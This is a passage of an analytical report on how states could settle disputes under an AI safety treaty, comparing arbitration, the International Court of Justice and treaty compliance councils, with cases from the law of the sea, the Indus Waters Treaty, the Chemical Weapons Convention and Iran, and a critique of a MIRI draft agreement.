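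If A blocked D's AI model during hostile cyber operations between A and B, a panel following the 2019 ruling might well find that there was an emergency. General concern about what advanced models could do would probably not be enough, though A might try to rely on the words about military supplies if the model had military customers. The USMCA gives a state more freedom because its security exception does not list particular situations, so a panel would have little to check beyond the state's good faith.

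Before giving a panel power over training runs, A and B would need to settle whether B alone can judge when a security exception applies. If it can, B could end a case over D's undeclared run by saying the run was for B's army. A and B could instead let B withhold the model's purpose and technical details on security grounds but still require it to give notice of the run's size and dates. A panel could then decide whether B had sent that notice without learning what the army wanted the model for.

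## Bringing a case to ad hoc arbitration or the International Court of Justice

A and B can get a binding ruling without a trade agreement by writing a clause into the safety treaty that sends disputes to arbitrators or to the International Court of Justice. Either could apply the treaty's promises on notice, testing and safeguards directly, whether or not D's secret training run had reduced A's exports. But the two states have to set up a new arbitral tribunal for each dispute, and a state that expects to lose has little reason to help.

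### How states build a tribunal

If both states accepted arbitration in the treaty, A can start the case alone. Otherwise both must sign a special agreement that sets out the question and the arbitrators' powers. Croatia and Slovenia signed one for their disputed border in 2009, while Slovenia was delaying Croatia's entry into the European Union. B would feel no such pressure if D could release its model while the governments argued about whether to arbitrate.

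Annex VII of the law of the sea convention is a good model of consent given in advance. A state that joins the convention may choose among four procedures, including the International Court of Justice. If it chooses none, or if the two sides have chosen differently, the case goes to arbitration under Annex VII, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* explains. A state may exclude a few subjects from these procedures, such as sea boundaries and military activities.

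| Step | Rule in Annex VII | If the respondent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of claim | The complainant sends a written notice with its claim and reasons, and names one arbitrator | The case has begun anyway |
| Respondent's arbitrator | The respondent names one within 30 days | The complainant can ask the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to fill the seat |
| Other three members | The parties agree on them within 60 days | The same president appoints them |
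| Procedure | The tribunal sets its own rules unless the parties agree on some | The tribunal invites comments, then decides |
| Award | A majority decides, with no appeal unless the parties agreed on one beforehand | The award still binds the absent state |
| Costs | Equal shares, unless the tribunal decides otherwise | The complainant can advance both shares and claim one back |

Lawyers call the office that fills empty seats the appointing authority. Without one, B could stop a case by never naming an arbitrator.

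A tribunal also needs a registry to pass on documents, hold the parties' deposits and arrange hearings. States usually hire the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague for this. Despite its name, it has no bench of judges that hears cases, and news reports often credit it with rulings that arbitrators made. In June 2026 it was administering seven arbitrations between states and 90 under investment treaties or investment laws, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026).

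The parties pay for the arbitrators, the registry and their own lawyers. In one case described below, the respondent did not pay its half of the deposits, €625,000, which implies a total of about €1.25 million for the tribunal and registry. That cost would hardly deter a government worried about a dangerous model from bringing a case.

The time a case takes is the greater drawback. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's web page, which has not been updated for several years, lists 14 cases under Annex VII. Seven had ended in a final award, the fastest after two years and two months and the median after three years and nine months. Four others ended without a ruling on the merits, three of them because the parties had reached an agreement.

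Letting each side name an arbitrator gives it some confidence that someone on the tribunal will understand its case, but it also creates a risk of improper contact between the arbitrator and that side. In 2015, newspapers published recordings in which the arbitrator named by Slovenia in its border dispute with Croatia discussed the tribunal's confidential deliberations with Slovenia's representative. Both resigned, and Croatia withdrew from the arbitration. The tribunal replaced the arbitrator and issued its award in 2017, but Croatia has never accepted it.

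### Two respondents that stayed away

If the respondent does not appear, Annex VII lets the complainant ask the tribunal to continue. Before ruling in the complainant's favor, the arbitrators must satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law.

The Philippines began its case over the South China Sea in January 2013. China returned the notice and refused to take part, so the president of the law of the sea tribunal named an arbitrator in China's place and then the three neutral members. China argued in a public position paper that the dispute was about sovereignty over islands, which the convention does not cover, and about sea boundaries, which China had excluded in 2006. The arbitrators treated this paper as a formal objection and held a separate hearing on it. In October 2015 they accepted jurisdiction over seven of the Philippines' fifteen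 points and postponed the decision on jurisdiction over most of the others until they had heard the whole case.

The final award of July 2016 covered much more than fishing. The arbitrators found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights over resources in most of the South China Sea, and that it had violated Philippine rights by building an artificial island at Mischief Reef. But they declined to rule on a stand-off between ships at Second Thomas Shoal, because it was a military activity and so outside their jurisdiction.

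China called the award null and void. In 2025 its coast guard was still driving Filipino boats away from Scarborough Shoal, where the arbitrators had found that China unlawfully kept out traditional fishermen. The Philippines gained a legal position that other governments cite when they criticise China, but it did not regain control of the waters.

The *Arctic Sunrise* case ended differently. In September 2013, Russian forces boarded the Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship after a protest at an oil platform and detained the 30 people on board. The Netherlands started arbitration in October. Russia did not take part, arguing that it had excluded disputes over law enforcement at sea from arbitration. The tribunal found that the exclusion did not cover this case, and in 2015 it ruled that Russia had acted unlawfully. In July 2017 it ordered Russia to pay about €5.4 million, including the €625,000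 that the Netherlands had advanced for Russia's share of the arbitration costs.

Russia had released the detainees under a domestic amnesty in late 2013 and the ship in 2014. In May 2019 the two governments announced a settlement in which Russia paid €2.7 million, about half the award.

Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that compliance may depend on what the respondent stands to lose. Russia could pay a modest sum for a past event without giving up anything it valued, whereas China would have had to give up control of a sea it regards as its own. If arbitrators ordered B to pay for a late notice, B might eventually pay something, but an order to stop the release of a model that B's government considered vital would be more like the order China ignored.

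### The two tracks of the Indus Waters Treaty

In 1960, India and Pakistan divided six rivers between them in a treaty that the World Bank helped negotiate. Pakistan has the use of the three western rivers, but India may build hydroelectric plants on them within detailed limits, such as how much water a reservoir can hold back.

The treaty is designed to match the decision-maker to the question. A commission with one engineer from each state first looks for an agreed answer. If the commission cannot agree, either state can send listed technical questions to a neutral expert, a senior engineer whose decision is binding. A court of arbitration, made up of lawyers and engineers, can decide legal disputes and any technical ones that neither state has already taken to the expert.

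Both tracks have worked. Pakistan requested a neutral expert in January 2005, and the expert ruled on one Indian dam in February 2007. In 2013 a court of arbitration decided a dispute over the Kishenganga plant. India took part, although it had at first questioned the court's jurisdiction.

The trouble began when the two states chose different dispute settlement procedures for the same plants. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on the Competence of the Court* (2023) gives the first part of the chronology.

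| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Pakistan tells India that it wants a neutral expert to examine the design of two plants, Kishenganga and Ratle |
| February 2016 | Pakistan withdraws that request and moves towards arbitration |
| 19 August 2016 | Pakistan files its request for a court of arbitration |
| 4 October 2016 | India asks the World Bank to appoint a neutral expert |
| 12 December 2016 | The World Bank pauses both appointments |
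| 31 March 2022 | The World Bank ends the pause |
| October 2022 | The expert and the court are both in place |
| July 2023 | The court unanimously rejects India's objections to its jurisdiction |
| April 2025 | India puts the treaty "in abeyance" after an attack in Pahalgam kills 26 people |
| June 2025 | The court rules that the abeyance does not affect its jurisdiction |
| August 2025 and May 2026 | The court interprets the treaty's limits on new plants |
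| 31 August 2026 | The court rules that the treaty remains in force and temporarily restricts work at Ratle |

India argues that the treaty forbids parallel proceedings on the same questions and that the neutral expert was the proper route, as The Wire's *India Rejects Hague Court of Arbitration’s Indus Waters Treaty Award* reports. It can point to a provision that rules out the steps towards arbitration on any question "while it is being dealt with by a Neutral Expert". The court replied that Pakistan had filed its request 46 days before India went to the World Bank, so no expert was dealing with any question at the time. The court would have had to decline the questions if an expert had already been examining exactly the same ones. It also thought the two bodies could properly work side by side on different questions.

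Still, as India had warned, the two bodies could reach incompatible conclusions about the same dam. The World Bank had also worried about running both processes, and in 2023 the neutral expert turned down the court's offer to coordinate.

India also could not stop the court by refusing to appoint its two arbitrators, because three neutral members and two others are enough for the seven-member court to work. India took no part in selecting the neutral members either, so an official drew lots to decide who would appoint them. The people chosen were the president of the World Bank, the president of Imperial College London and the chief justice of the United States. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Revisiting the Indus Waters Treaty* (2023) connects India's absence to earlier absences by China and Russia, which also did not stop the tribunals in their cases.

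The Indus Waters Treaty lets one party request a court of arbitration on its own. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) instead states that awards bind only when both sides agree to set up the tribunal, which is close to India's position. In its 2023 award, the court held that India had accepted binding awards when it ratified the treaty, even in cases where it did not take part.

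The World Bank was the weak point, because it had only administrative tasks but still froze the case for more than five years. The court later called the bank's role "ministerial", meaning that it should pass requests on without judging them, and found that it should delay only if both states ask. By then one of Pakistan's arbitrators was no longer available.

### What the rulings since 2025 have achieved

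In June 2025 the court held that India could not end its jurisdiction by suspending the treaty, as Dawn's *The Hague court delivers major blow to India’s IWT suspension* (2025) reported. The ruling follows a general rule that a tribunal's jurisdiction depends on the situation on the day the case begins. If B withdrew from the safety treaty a week after A filed its claim, the case would normally continue.

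The August 2026 ruling dealt with the suspension itself. According to ThePrint, the court rejected each of the grounds that India appeared to rely on. States would probably raise two of these grounds again in an AI dispute.

India accused Pakistan of sponsoring terrorism. The court answered that even if this were true, it would not be a material breach of a treaty that deals only with the use of rivers. By the same reasoning, B could not suspend a treaty on training runs because A had spied on its ministries. B would have a better argument if A had hacked the system through which the two governments exchanged notices.

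India also claimed that circumstances had fundamentally changed, partly through advances in dam technology. The court found that the changes India cited had been foreseeable, had not been central to the original bargain, or did not radically alter India's duties. A state that signs an AI treaty can hardly claim later that it did not expect the technology to advance, so this defence should fail there too unless the advance radically altered the state's duties under the treaty.

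These rulings appear to have changed little in practice. India does not recognise the court, and its foreign ministry said the court's pronouncements "will have no effect on India's actions", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *India rejects tribunal decision on India-Pakistan water sharing treaty* (2026). The Tribune's *‘Illegal body’: India rejects Hague court’s Indus Waters Treaty ruling* reports that India is keeping the treaty in abeyance. The unanimous decisions in Pakistan's favour may help it in a later negotiation.

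### Whether an AI treaty should copy the split

A neutral expert can be useful because a government may accept an engineer where it would refuse a judge. India started the expert proceedings and signed the expert's terms of engagement in 2023, while it boycotted the court. But in November 2025 Pakistan's foreign ministry said that India was no longer attending the expert's meetings. The proceedings have also been slow. The World Bank appointed the expert in October 2022, and the case was still pending in July 2026, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)*. The parties expect his decision in July 2027.

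In an AI case, the technical questions would also depend on legal ones. Before an expert could add up D's operations, someone would have to decide whether its two linked training runs count as one. If A took that question to arbitrators while B took the question about the chips to an expert, the expert might spend a year measuring the wrong total.

A and B should therefore copy the mix of lawyers and engineers on the tribunal, but not the two separate routes for bringing a case. A single tribunal could hear the whole case and send specific questions to an expert when needed. The law of the sea convention has a related design in the United Nations' *Annex VIII. Special Arbitration*, under which specialists sit as arbitrators in disputes over subjects such as fisheries and pollution. The parties can also agree to ask such a tribunal only to establish the facts. No state seems to have used special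 arbitration, so its advantages are untested.

### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice already has judges, rules and a registry, so B could not delay a case by refusing to appoint an arbitrator. The United Nations pays for the court, and the parties pay only for their own lawyers. Fifteen judges sit on most cases, and a party with no judge of its nationality on the bench can name one for the case. But the parties have much less influence over who decides than in arbitration, and they usually have to argue in public, which matters if the evidence includes a developer's trade secrets.

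The court still needs both states' consent. They can give it through a special agreement, a clause in the safety treaty or general declarations accepting its jurisdiction. A respondent can also consent after the complainant has filed its case.

About 75 states have made general declarations accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, many with exceptions. Each side can rely on the other's exceptions, so if a complainant has excluded disputes over national security, the respondent may use that exclusion against it. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has a declaration in force.

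The United States made a declaration accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946. In 1984 the court held that it could hear Nicaragua's case over US support for the contras. The United States then withdrew from the case and ended its declaration, effective April 1986. Two months later the court ruled against it. The judges wrote that a state that does not appear "remains a party to the case, and is bound by the eventual judgment".

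The United States has since limited other ways of bringing it before the court. In 2005, after losing a case about Mexican prisoners on death row, it left the protocol that let states bring consular disputes to the court. In 2018 it announced that it would leave the equivalent protocol on diplomatic relations. It still accepts the court's jurisdiction under some older treaties.

In 1972, the government in Beijing told the United Nations that it did not recognise the declaration the previous Chinese government had made in 1946. It has made none of its own and usually opts out of clauses that would send treaty disputes to the court. It prefers negotiation and mediation, and in 2025 it led the founding of the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong.

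Neither government has shown any sign of making a new declaration, so an AI treaty between them would need its own clause on disputes. But both have a long habit of opting out of such clauses when a treaty allows it. The drafters could forbid opting out, though one of the two states might then not ratify.

### When a state that suffered no harm can sue

B owes its promises directly to A, so A can bring a claim over a missing notice even if D's model never hurts anyone. It is less clear whether, under a treaty with 60 parties, a small state with no developers of its own could bring the same claim against a large one.

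The leading case began in November 2019, when The Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had suffered no injury, and that if any state could complain, it was Bangladesh, to which hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled. But Bangladesh had a reservation to the clause of the Genocide Convention that gives the court jurisdiction.

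In July 2022 the court rejected the objection by 15 votes to one. All parties to the convention have a common interest in preventing genocide, so each owes its duties to all the others, and any of them may ask the court to rule on a breach. Lawyers call such duties *erga omnes partes*, Latin for "towards all the parties". A complainant does not have to show special harm or share the victims' nationality, and Bangladesh's special position did not take away The Gambia's right to bring the case.

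A safety treaty could contain duties of the same kind. If its preamble described the loss of control over AI as a danger to all humanity, a court would have good grounds to treat a ban on certain training runs as a duty owed to every party. A duty to send notices might be different, because two states could exchange notices solely for each other's benefit. The drafters can avoid disagreement over this by stating which duties any party may enforce.

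The argument for letting every party sue is that the largest states might otherwise overlook each other's breaches. China and the United States could each keep quiet about the other's secret training run, and a third state would have no way to object. But the prospect of complaints from 60 governments, some politically motivated, could keep those two states out of the treaty. A compromise would let a state without a direct injury seek a declaration that a breach occurred and an order to stop it, but not compensation.

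A state with the right to sue still needs the other state's consent to the court's jurisdiction. The Gambia could bring its case because Myanmar had accepted the convention's clause giving the court jurisdiction. It could not have brought the same complaint against China or the United States without their agreement, since both have reservations to that clause. Cases can also take years, and the court heard the main arguments in this one in January 2026, more than six years after The Gambia filed.

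### A clause for A and B

The following invented wording would give A and B an arbitral tribunal that can work without B's help:

1. Either party may submit a dispute about the interpretation or application of this treaty to arbitration by written notice, once 15 days have passed since it requested consultations. No further consent is necessary.
2. The tribunal has five members. The complainant names one in its notice, and the respondent names one within 10 days. Within 20 days of the notice the parties agree on the other three: a president experienced in international law, and two people with practical experience of training, testing or securing AI models. None of the three may be a national of either party.
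3. If a seat is still empty after these periods, the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration fills it within 7 days. If the Secretary-General does not act in time, the most senior judge of the International Court of Justice who is not a national of either party does so. Neither may delay an appointment unless both parties ask in writing.
4. The tribunal decides whether it has jurisdiction. If a party does not appear, the tribunal continues, but it must satisfy itself that the claim is well founded in fact and law.
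5. Only the tribunal may refer a technical question to an outside expert, and it sets the question and the deadline.
6. The tribunal gives its award within 90 days of its formation, and may extend this once by 30 days. The award is final and binding.
7. If a party suspends or leaves the treaty, the tribunal may still decide disputes about its earlier conduct.
8. The parties share the costs equally unless the tribunal decides otherwise. If one does not pay, the other may advance its share and recover it.

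Each choice has a serious alternative.

| Point | Choice in the draft | Argument for it | Alternative, and the argument for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Compulsory | B cannot veto the case after A has accused it | Consent case by case: a powerful state may refuse to ratify anything stronger |
| Size | Five members | One poor appointment does less damage | Three: they cost less and can find hearing dates sooner |
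| Technical knowledge | Two technical members | They can read D's logs and question its engineers themselves | Lawyers advised by experts: both parties can read the advice and answer it |
| Default appointment | One named official, with a substitute | An official can act within days | Drawing lots: there is nobody to lobby |
| Absent party's seat | Somebody else fills it | The complainant's nominee has one vote in five | Leave it open: the absent state has a way back |
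| Deadline | 90 days | The model may be obsolete in a year | No fixed limit: a rushed award is easier to attack |

If an absent party's seat stays empty, the other party's appointees make up a larger share of the tribunal. India's seats on the Indus court stayed empty, and Pakistan appointed two of the five members. Their independence is not in doubt, but the arrangement gives India something to criticise. In its case against China, the Philippines named only one of the five arbitrators, because the appointing authority filled China's seat.

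Compulsory jurisdiction will be the hardest point to negotiate. A and B could make arbitration compulsory for the duties on notice and testing, where the tribunal mostly checks records, and require both parties' consent to arbitrate whether safeguards were "appropriate". B would then know roughly what it could lose. A would give up the right to challenge weak safeguards, but it would probably accept that if B would otherwise refuse to ratify the clause.

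The draft is fast by the standards of arbitration between states. Suppose A requests consultations on 1 June and B ignores every letter. A sends its notice on 16 June, the last arbitrator is appointed by 13 July, and the award is due on 11 October, 132 days after A's first request and 40 days after D plans to release its model. If the two states had appointed a standing tribunal when the treaty entered into force, they would have saved 27 days, but the award would still come too late, on 14 September. The tribunal would therefore also need the power to order B to hold back the release while the case was pending.

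## Using a treaty's own compliance body instead of a tribunal

Governments that sign arms control treaties usually send suspected breaches to the treaty's own compliance body, often called an executive council or a board, rather than wait for an award like the one A would receive on 11 October. The council already exists when a suspicion arises, so the parties do not have to appoint arbitrators, and it can consider suspicions that are still too weak to support a legal claim. A could bring satellite images of D's busy data centre to a council in April, whereas before a tribunal A would have to allege a breach and prove it.

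A council can also send inspectors, negotiate a partial solution and organise sanctions. Its members may see intelligence that a government would not give to a court. But the main reason to use a council is probably that a state does not want five judges to make the final decision when it believes its survival is at stake.

The drawback is that council members are governments, with their own allies and commercial interests. They need not treat similar cases alike, explain their decision or reach one at all. A state that loses can say that its rivals outvoted it, and it will often be partly right. How much this matters depends on the voting rules, especially on what happens when members cannot agree.

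### Asking questions under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, possession and use of chemical weapons, and 193 states have joined it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out its inspections, and an Executive Council of 41 elected states supervises compliance. Article IX of the convention sets out the procedures for a suspected breach.

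| Step | What starts it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question to the suspected state | Any party's request | 10 days to answer |
| Question through the Council | Any party's request | 24 hours to forward it, 10 days to answer |
| Further questions, with a possible report by experts | The requesting state finds the answer inadequate | None |
| Special session of the Council, which may recommend measures | The requesting state is still dissatisfied | None |
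| Special session of the Conference, where all parties sit | A party's request, if a third of the parties support it | After 60 days, or earlier if urgent |
| Challenge inspection | Any party's request, at any point | At least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive |

States have tested the earlier steps on Russia. In August 2020 someone poisoned the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a Novichok nerve agent. On 5 October 2021, 45 states asked Russia what it had done to investigate. Meier and Kelle (2021) note that these states presented the matter as a possible failure to enforce the ban at home, and did not accuse Russia of running a weapons programme. This gave Russia a way to cooperate without admitting guilt.

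Russia replied two days later with a 235-page document and its own questions for Germany, France and Sweden, whose laboratories had confirmed the poison. By November it was evaluating the answers in its *Assessment of the Responses of the United Kingdom, Germany, France, and Sweden* (2021). The Western states repeated their questions that month. After Navalny died in prison in February 2024, 47 States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention complained in their *Joint Statement on the Tragic Death of Aleksey Navalny* that Russia had never given a substantive answer.

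In early 2026, five European states concluded that a second poison, the frog toxin epibatidine, had killed him, and this time they sent their questions through the Council. Germany (2026) told the other members that the case revealed a second undeclared weapons programme. According to the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026), the note passing on the request is dated 5 March and the Council's chair circulated Russia's response on 13 March, so Russia met the ten-day deadline.

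A state can answer by the deadline and still leave open whether its answer is true, or even whether the treaty applies. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* reports that Russia's representative argued that toxins belong only under the separate treaty on biological weapons. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* says the OPCW's Director-General disagreed. In October 2026 Britain was still accusing Russia of the poisoning before the Council (FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*). Similarly, if A asked B about D's 90 days of computing, B could send 200 pages on time, ask about A's own data centres, and argue that serving customers lies outside the treaty.

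### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

Any party can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory. The inspected state must let the team in, but it can negotiate managed access to protect unrelated secrets.

The inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. The Council can do this only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and only by a three-quarters majority of all its members, which is 31 of 41. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both states sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and any nine of them can ensure the inspection goes ahead by not voting to stop it.

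This reverses the usual effect of a deadlock. Most Council decisions of substance need a two-thirds majority, as the OPCW's *Executive Council* explains, so an accused state with enough allies can block them. To block a challenge inspection, it would need those allies to act together overnight. The nuclear test ban treaty, which has never entered into force, is more cautious and would require 30 of its council's 51 members to vote for an inspection. It also asks states to try to clarify a suspicion first, a step that has received far less attention than inspections, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024).

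No public record shows that any state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never requested one. Writing about the Navalny case, Meier and Kelle doubted that such a focused inspection would expose illicit work and thought Russia might demand inspections in return. A small stock of poison can also be driven away before inspectors arrive, and if they find nothing, the accused state can claim that they proved its innocence.

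The request itself carries risks for the accuser. It must include the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal how it spies. If the Council finds that the accuser abused the procedure, it can consider making it pay part of the cost. States can also involve inspectors in gentler ways, such as by requesting a technical assistance visit on their own territory. FDD (2026), a hawkish American think tank, urged the five accusers to request such a visit to verify their claims, and to push for an OPCW investigation inside Russia.

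An unused inspection right may still deter cheating, because a government planning a secret laboratory cannot be sure that no one will use it. But that deterrent has probably weakened over 29 years. An AI treaty could keep the threat of inspection credible by requiring a few short-notice inspections each year, so that a visit would not be a public accusation.

### From the Council to the United Nations

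After an inspection or other finding, the Council can ask a state to correct the problem and can also recommend measures to the Conference. It takes particularly grave and urgent cases directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

Syria went through much of this process. In April 2020, OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons three years earlier. In July the Council gave Syria 90 days to take several measures, including declaring its remaining stocks. HSToday reported that the Council would recommend action by the Conference if Syria failed, and that it also ordered inspections twice a year at two sites linked to the attacks. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its voting rights by 87 votes to 15.

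The Assad government still did not fully disclose its chemical weapons program. Cooperation improved after rebels overthrew it in December 2024, and by October 2026 Britain was welcoming the restoration of Syria's rights. The suspension gave the new government rights to regain, but there is little sign that it changed the Assad government's behavior. Stronger pressure would have had to come from the Security Council, where Russia and China had vetoed sanctions over Syria's chemical weapons in February 2017.

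An accused state can at least lose its seat on the treaty body that judges compliance. Russia still has its veto on the UN Security Council, but it failed for the third time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW Executive Council, for the 2026–2028 term, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026-2028*.

### Iran and the difference between a finding and a decision

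The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme shows how far apart inspectors' findings and governments' decisions can be. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons. Its inspectors report what they found and what they could not verify, through the Director General, to a 35-state Board of Governors. The Board then votes on whether this amounts to non-compliance and whether to report it to the Security Council.

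| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What happened | Nature of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May | The IAEA's Director General | Reported on undeclared nuclear work at three sites, most of it decades old, and on Iran's failure to explain it | Technical finding |
| 12 June | The Board | Found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions | Legal conclusion, reached by political vote |
| 13 and 22 June | Israel, then the United States | Bombed Iranian nuclear sites | Force, without any decision of the Board |
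| 28 August | France, Germany and the United Kingdom | Told the Security Council that Iran was significantly failing to perform the 2015 nuclear deal | Political choice with an automatic legal effect |
| 19 September | The Security Council | Failed to adopt a resolution keeping UN sanctions lifted | Political vote |
| 27 September, New York time | Nobody | The old sanctions returned | Automatic effect |

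The Board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities, a narrower finding than many accounts suggest. The Board did not say that Iran was building a bomb, and the Director General, Rafael Grossi, said a few days later that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make one. Iran dismissed the resolution as political. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, and states' votes were fairly easy to predict from their alliances. But the inspectors' report did not depend on the vote, and even governments that abstained had to take account of it.

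The Board can also delay the consequences of a finding. In September 2005 it found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, but it waited until February 2006 to report the case to the Security Council while governments tried to negotiate. In an AI case, the model in dispute could fall behind the frontier during a similar delay.

The sanctions returned through another procedure, in the 2015 deal between Iran and six powers. A state with a complaint took it first to a joint commission of the participants, which had 15 days. Foreign ministers could have another 15, and a three-member advisory board could give a non-binding opinion in the same period. After five more days the complainant could stop performing its own duties or notify the Security Council. Unless the Council then adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, they came back. On paper the whole route took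 65 days:

15 (commission) + 15 (ministers or advisers) + 5 (last attempt) + 30 (Security Council) = 65 days

Diplomats call the last step "snapback". Like a challenge inspection, it goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. A permanent member of the Security Council could veto a resolution to keep sanctions on Iran lifted, but it could not veto their return. In September 2025 only four of the fifteen members voted to keep sanctions lifted, so the resolution failed without the European states needing to use their vetoes.

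Snapback had consequences, but it left the legal dispute unresolved. Iran, Russia and China argued that the three European governments had no right to start the process because they had broken the deal themselves and had not completed the earlier steps. The Europeans replied that they had invoked the dispute procedure in January 2020. No judge could decide who was right, and the two groups later disagreed about whether the sanctions were legally in force. An earlier dispute over the same clause arose in 2020, when the United States tried to use it two years after leaving the deal and most of the Security Council refused to go along. A tribunal with a week to decide only whether the complainant was entitled to trigger snapback might have avoided both disputes.

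### A missile dispute without an arbiter

The United States and the Soviet Union had even fewer means of resolving disputes under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty created a Special Verification Commission where the parties' diplomats could meet to discuss disputes, but it had no neutral member and no voting procedure. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001.

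In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile. Russia at first said it did not know which missile the United States meant. In late 2017 the United States identified it as the 9M729, and Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it could fly more than 500 kilometres.

The American case depended on combining two sets of tests. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile over a longer distance from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to US intelligence, Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. Together, the tests would show that the 9M729 was a ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. Washington said it had given Moscow details of the tests, but it published few of those details, partly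 to protect its sources, so outside experts could check little of the argument.

Russia showed the missile's container and launcher to foreign military attachés in January 2019 and said the missile had a range of 480 kilometres. The Americans did not attend, arguing that looking at the container could not establish the missile's range. Russia also accused the United States of breaches, including over launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. NATO's members backed the American accusation. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

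An arbiter probably would not have saved the treaty, because the United States also worried about China, which had many such missiles and had never been a party, and Russia might have ignored an adverse ruling. But a neutral inspection team could have asked for the missile's fuel capacity and test records, and other governments would have had better evidence than two opposing statements. A's satellite images of D's data centre also leave other governments without neutral evidence.

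### Helping a state back into compliance

The compliance procedure of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, is based on the assumption that a state in breach may be unable to comply. Its Implementation Committee has ten members from different regions. Another party can raise a case, as can the treaty's secretariat when the figures look wrong, and a state can report itself. The committee looks for an amicable solution and sends recommendations to the meeting of all parties. A state involved in the case may not help to write or adopt those recommendations.

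States have reason to report their own non-compliance because the response is usually a plan to help them comply. In 1995, Russia and several neighbours warned that they would miss the Montreal Protocol's deadline for ending production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The parties accepted a later timetable and restricted trade in the chemicals, and foreign donors helped pay to close the factories. Russian production ended in 2000. The parties can also issue a caution or suspend a state's privileges under the treaty, but they use these measures less readily than assistance.

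This procedure would suit some AI breaches well. If B had too few inspectors to check its developers, it could tell a committee so and receive trained testers and a deadline for catching up, whereas a tribunal would only find a breach. The procedure would suit a secret training run much less. A government that hides a run because it expects a military advantage does not need help to comply, and it may use a year of friendly correspondence to continue the run. The ozone parties could also rely on cheaper substitutes for the banned chemicals, which made compliance more attractive over time, but there may be no substitute for a more capable model.

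### The council in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft borrows heavily from the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure and speeds it up. Under Article XI, a party with a concern about another party notifies that party, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The other party must acknowledge this within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues halved the convention's ten days because AI moves quickly, and they suggest that even five may be too many.

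If the answer does not resolve the matter, the concerned party can ask the Council to adjudicate. The Council initially consists of only the United States and China. It can order extra monitoring, require a state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The draft sets no deadline for the ruling, though the drafters hope the procedure will be quick enough that states wait for it before acting.

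Article X appears to let an accused Council member block an inspection. A challenge inspection "requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council", and no rule in the draft's articles on disputes and voting excludes the accused member. The draft models the inspection on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses that treaty's voting rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council's members vote against it.

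| Accused state | Can it stop a challenge inspection? |
|---|---|
| The United States or China | Yes, by withholding its consent |
| A member that joins the Council later | Yes, in the same way |
| An ordinary party | Not by voting, but it can reject proposed inspectors, and a friendly Council member can withhold consent |
| A state outside the agreement | It has no vote, but it has never promised to let inspectors in |

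For an ordinary party, pre-approved lists of inspectors might limit delays. Once the Council has agreed to an inspection, the state must grant access within 24 hours. The draft also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one party's territory. But the Council also needs consensus for all "proactive" decisions, which probably include a finding that a party broke the agreement. An accused superpower could then block both the inspection and the ruling.

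Scher and colleagues give these two states so much control because, they argue, no agreement would work without both, and a small Council can change the rules quickly. They also want to reassure each side while restricting its freedom as little as possible. They do not expect either state to rely on the Council for evidence, since each would run its own verification effort and receive everything the technical body collects, and inspectors would already be present at declared data centres. The veto would therefore matter most for undeclared sites, which are also where a state most needs a challenge inspection. Scher and colleagues say that without a credible threat of detection, each side may fear that its rival is cheating.

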